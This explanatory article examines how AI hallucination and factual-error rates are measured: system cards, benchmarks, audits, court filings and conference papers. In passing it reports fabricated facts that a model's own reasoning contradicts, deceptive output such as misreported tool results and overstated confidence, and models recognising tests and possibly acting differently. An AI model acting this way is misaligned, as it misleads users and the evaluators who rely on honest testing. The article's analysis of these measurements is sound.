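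In HalluHard's legal conversations, the same model got 35.6% of its cited claims wrong, also with search on. Part of the difference is probably that HalluHard's simulated user asks for specific precedents, while many ChatGPT users may ask simpler legal questions, such as how much notice a landlord has to give. The grading also differs, because HalluHard's judge fails a correct statement of the law if any detail of its citation is wrong, whereas OpenAI's judge looks for factual errors. OpenAI's rate is therefore a better guide for a tenant asking about notice, while HalluHard's is more useful to a lawyer who needs the citations.

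Error rates from different system cards are also hard to compare. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports that the December card gave GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% by claim and 7.3% by reply. Four months earlier, OpenAI had put the same model's rates at 4.5% and 4.8%, so the rate by claim had fallen by about three-quarters while the rate by reply had risen by about half.

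The model probably didn't become much better and worse at the same time. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the judge or the way it divided replies into claims. If a new judge split each reply into more claims, the share of wrong claims would fall even if the replies were no better. Only comparisons within one system card are reasonably safe. Aigazine reported error rates of 0.8% by claim and 5.8% by reply for GPT-5.2 Thinking, under a headline announcing a 40% reduction. OpenAI said the model performed on a par with its predecessors or slightly better.

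### Requests that earlier models got wrong

In 2026, OpenAI put more emphasis on difficult requests. The company said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors (The Verge, 2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports factual error rates on three sets of prompts: ones typical of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, conversations flagged by users, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's was over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* counts replies with at least one error instead of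 counting individual claims. On financial, medical and legal prompts, such replies were 68% less common for Sol and 62% less common for Luna.

According to the August card, its rates don't reflect how often ChatGPT makes errors in ordinary use. The percentage reductions also don't show how high the error rate remains, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to check an answer. A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%.

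Flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 5% of all requests wrong, but not the same ones. If researchers test both models on requests that the old one got wrong, the old model will repeat many of its mistakes, while the new one may get only about 5% wrong and so seem far more reliable. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so flagged conversations will contain few subtle errors.

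OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports two measures for conversations in which users flagged an error: whether the model makes any factual error, and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. This could happen if the new model mostly replaced old errors with new ones, so the first measure is more informative.

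OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in flagged conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement was largest when the models did very little reasoning before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test, fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, with both at maximum reasoning effort.

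The 92% shows that Sol rarely declined a question when it lacked the answer. The August card describes a different release of Sol and reports how often claims were wrong, so the 92% doesn't conflict with OpenAI's account of Sol as an improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant.

### False statements that the model's own reasoning contradicts

OpenAI has also counted false statements in real conversations by comparing a model's replies with the reasoning it writes before them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the last reply in each sampled conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One kind, "fabricated facts", is presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't.

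The judge found fabricated facts in 267.7 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2, or about one in 370, and in 322.3 of every 100,000 by GPT-5.4. These rates exclude ordinary mistakes, in which nothing in the reasoning suggests that the answer is false. By Aigazine's figures, about 5.8% of GPT-5.2's replies contained a major factual error, more than 20 times its rate of fabricated facts. The prompts may not have been comparable, but the gap suggests that most errors are ordinary mistakes.

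At such low rates, a few false alarms can distort the count. If the judge wrongly flagged one honest reply in 1,000, false alarms would make up almost a third of GPT-5.4's total. The July 2026 system card describes the judge for fabricated facts as less precise than the others. The sample also leaves out business accounts, the Codex coding agent, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with file attachments. The rates therefore give little information about errors in reading uploaded documents.

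Williams and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a developer can predict such rates before releasing a model. They took conversations with the previous model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 127.2 fabrications per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 322.3. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. Across all 20 categories, though, predicted and actual rates for three models were strongly correlated (0.91). Williams and colleagues trace many of the largest prediction errors to differences between the simulated and real systems.

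Independent researchers can use a weaker version of this method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to publication in return for free access. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data. These averages cover all kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show how well WildChat would predict factual errors. WildChat could still provide a more realistic mix of requests than a set of trivia questions.

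Real requests also avoid the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read its own transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or a real user. In every group of tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.4% of the real conversations. The tests covered coding, mathematics and misbehaviour, and none was a standard hallucination benchmark. The finding doesn't show that models state facts more carefully when they recognise a test, but it is a reason for benchmark designers to check.

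Error rates on a benchmark and in real use can change in opposite directions. In its December 2025 card, OpenAI reported that 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's output in real traffic was deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The "deceptive" category includes made-up facts and citations, misreported tool results and overstated confidence. But on a test with questions about images the model never received, when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1.

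Prompts that combine a missing image with a strict answer format are probably uncommon in ChatGPT, so a large increase in errors on them could have little effect on the overall error rate. The test result would matter more than the overall rate to a company whose software sends images to a model and accepts only a number in return.

### Journalists' audit of news answers

An outside audit can test one kind of request against professional standards. In 2025, journalists in 18 countries chose questions about the news, put them to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and graded the answers for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. According to Particle.news' *Studies Flag Ongoing Chatbot Errors as OpenAI Publishes Mental-Health Usage Data*, 45% of more than 3,000 answers had significant problems, and 31% had faulty or missing citations or attributed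 claims to the wrong source.

The 45% counts answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing and missing context, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The closest figure to one is the roughly 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, which included invented details and outdated information.

That 20% is still far above the rate of under 1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking on news. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI counted claims and the journalists counted answers. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 18% of answers will contain at least one error. However, the journalists counted only answers with major problems. They also tested consumer products from four companies about six months before GPT-5.2 came out. Having the same journalists grade both generations on the same questions would show how much of the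 gap reflects progress.

The audit can't show how often chatbots give people misleading news in general, because users may ask about different events or word their questions less carefully. Unlike SimpleQA, it tests questions whose answers change over time, as the answers to news questions often do within a week.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Most tests use each question once or a few times in quick succession, so they can't detect changes over days or weeks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has therefore started to ask leading chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on matters of public debate.

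The first results, from autumn 2026, are in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Over ten weeks, the charity asked several chatbots 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff wrote benchmark answers and graded the replies by hand.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented an old figure or policy as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

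A single test is unreliable when a chatbot's answer changes from day to day. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a researcher who asks once will miss the error 90% of the time, while one in ten users will get the wrong answer. Ganesh and colleagues saw answers to recognition tests switch when only the prompt changed. In a public chatbot, changes could also come from chance, new search results or an update to the model, and researchers can't tell which from the daily answers alone.

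Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot. The results are good evidence of how stable the answers to those questions are, but weaker evidence about British civic information as a whole, and little evidence about recipes or programming. The questions aren't a random sample of what people ask, so a chatbot's error rate on them may be higher or lower than its rate on ordinary requests.

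The mistakes about the four nations suggest a gap in closed-book tests, where the question would name Scotland or Wales. A real user may not know that the rules differ and so won't mention where they live. The chatbot then has to notice that the answer depends on the nation, and either explain this or ask where the user lives.

### Legal research tools with a database

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases and statutes before a model writes an answer. The tests took place in 2024 and used just over 200 legal questions that the researchers wrote or selected in advance. Some questions contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it.

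The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Searching therefore helped but left many errors. In HalluHard, which tested newer models, a third of Claude Opus 4.5's legal claims were still wrong when it could search.

Two of the tools, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, had the same hallucination rate of about 17%, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or declined more than 60% of the time. Excluding incomplete answers and refusals, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 20% of its answers and Ask Practical Law AI in more than 40%.

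The study's questions were designed to cover different kinds of legal difficulty, so its error rates aren't estimates of how often the tools mislead a working lawyer. The products have also changed since 2024. The study's most durable finding is a type of error in which a tool links to a real case but misstates what the court decided.

### Invented citations in court filings and scientific papers

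In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became the best-known example of a problem that courts in many countries have since reported. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions that deal with AI-generated errors in filings.

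The number of cases can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. An invented citation is found only if an opponent or judge looks it up, so one in a minor dispute with no lawyer on the other side may never be found.

The number of court filings found to contain invented cases can rise even if models aren't getting worse. Suppose people prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 5% contain an invented case, and courts discover all of them. The count is 500. If the number of filings then rises to 100,000 and the error rate falls to 1%, the count doubles to 1,000. The count would also rise if judges checked filings more carefully, without any change in the models.

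The cases are still useful to test designers because they show a task that ordinary question answering leaves out. A lawyer often knows what conclusion the client needs and asks for authorities that support it. If none exist, the model should say so. SimpleQA does not test this because every question in it has an answer. A test could ask for precedents on points that no court has decided and count how often the model invents one.

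Court cases also show whether people check what a model writes. The person who filed the brief could have looked up each citation but didn't. A benchmark that grades only the model's output can't measure how many errors people catch, which depends on their skill, their deadline and how convincing the citation looks.

Invented references have appeared in scientific papers too. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had searched more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them. Because the number of papers searched is known, we can calculate that the company judged about 1% of them to contain at least one invented reference.

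That 1% is a rate for published papers, not models. Some authors didn't use AI for their references, and others will have removed false ones before submitting. In Naboulsi's tests, which had no such checks, open models fabricated 56.7% of citations after post-training. Both figures could be right because they describe different stages of the work and different ways of using a model. Researchers would need the drafts as well as the published papers to find out how many invented references authors catch.
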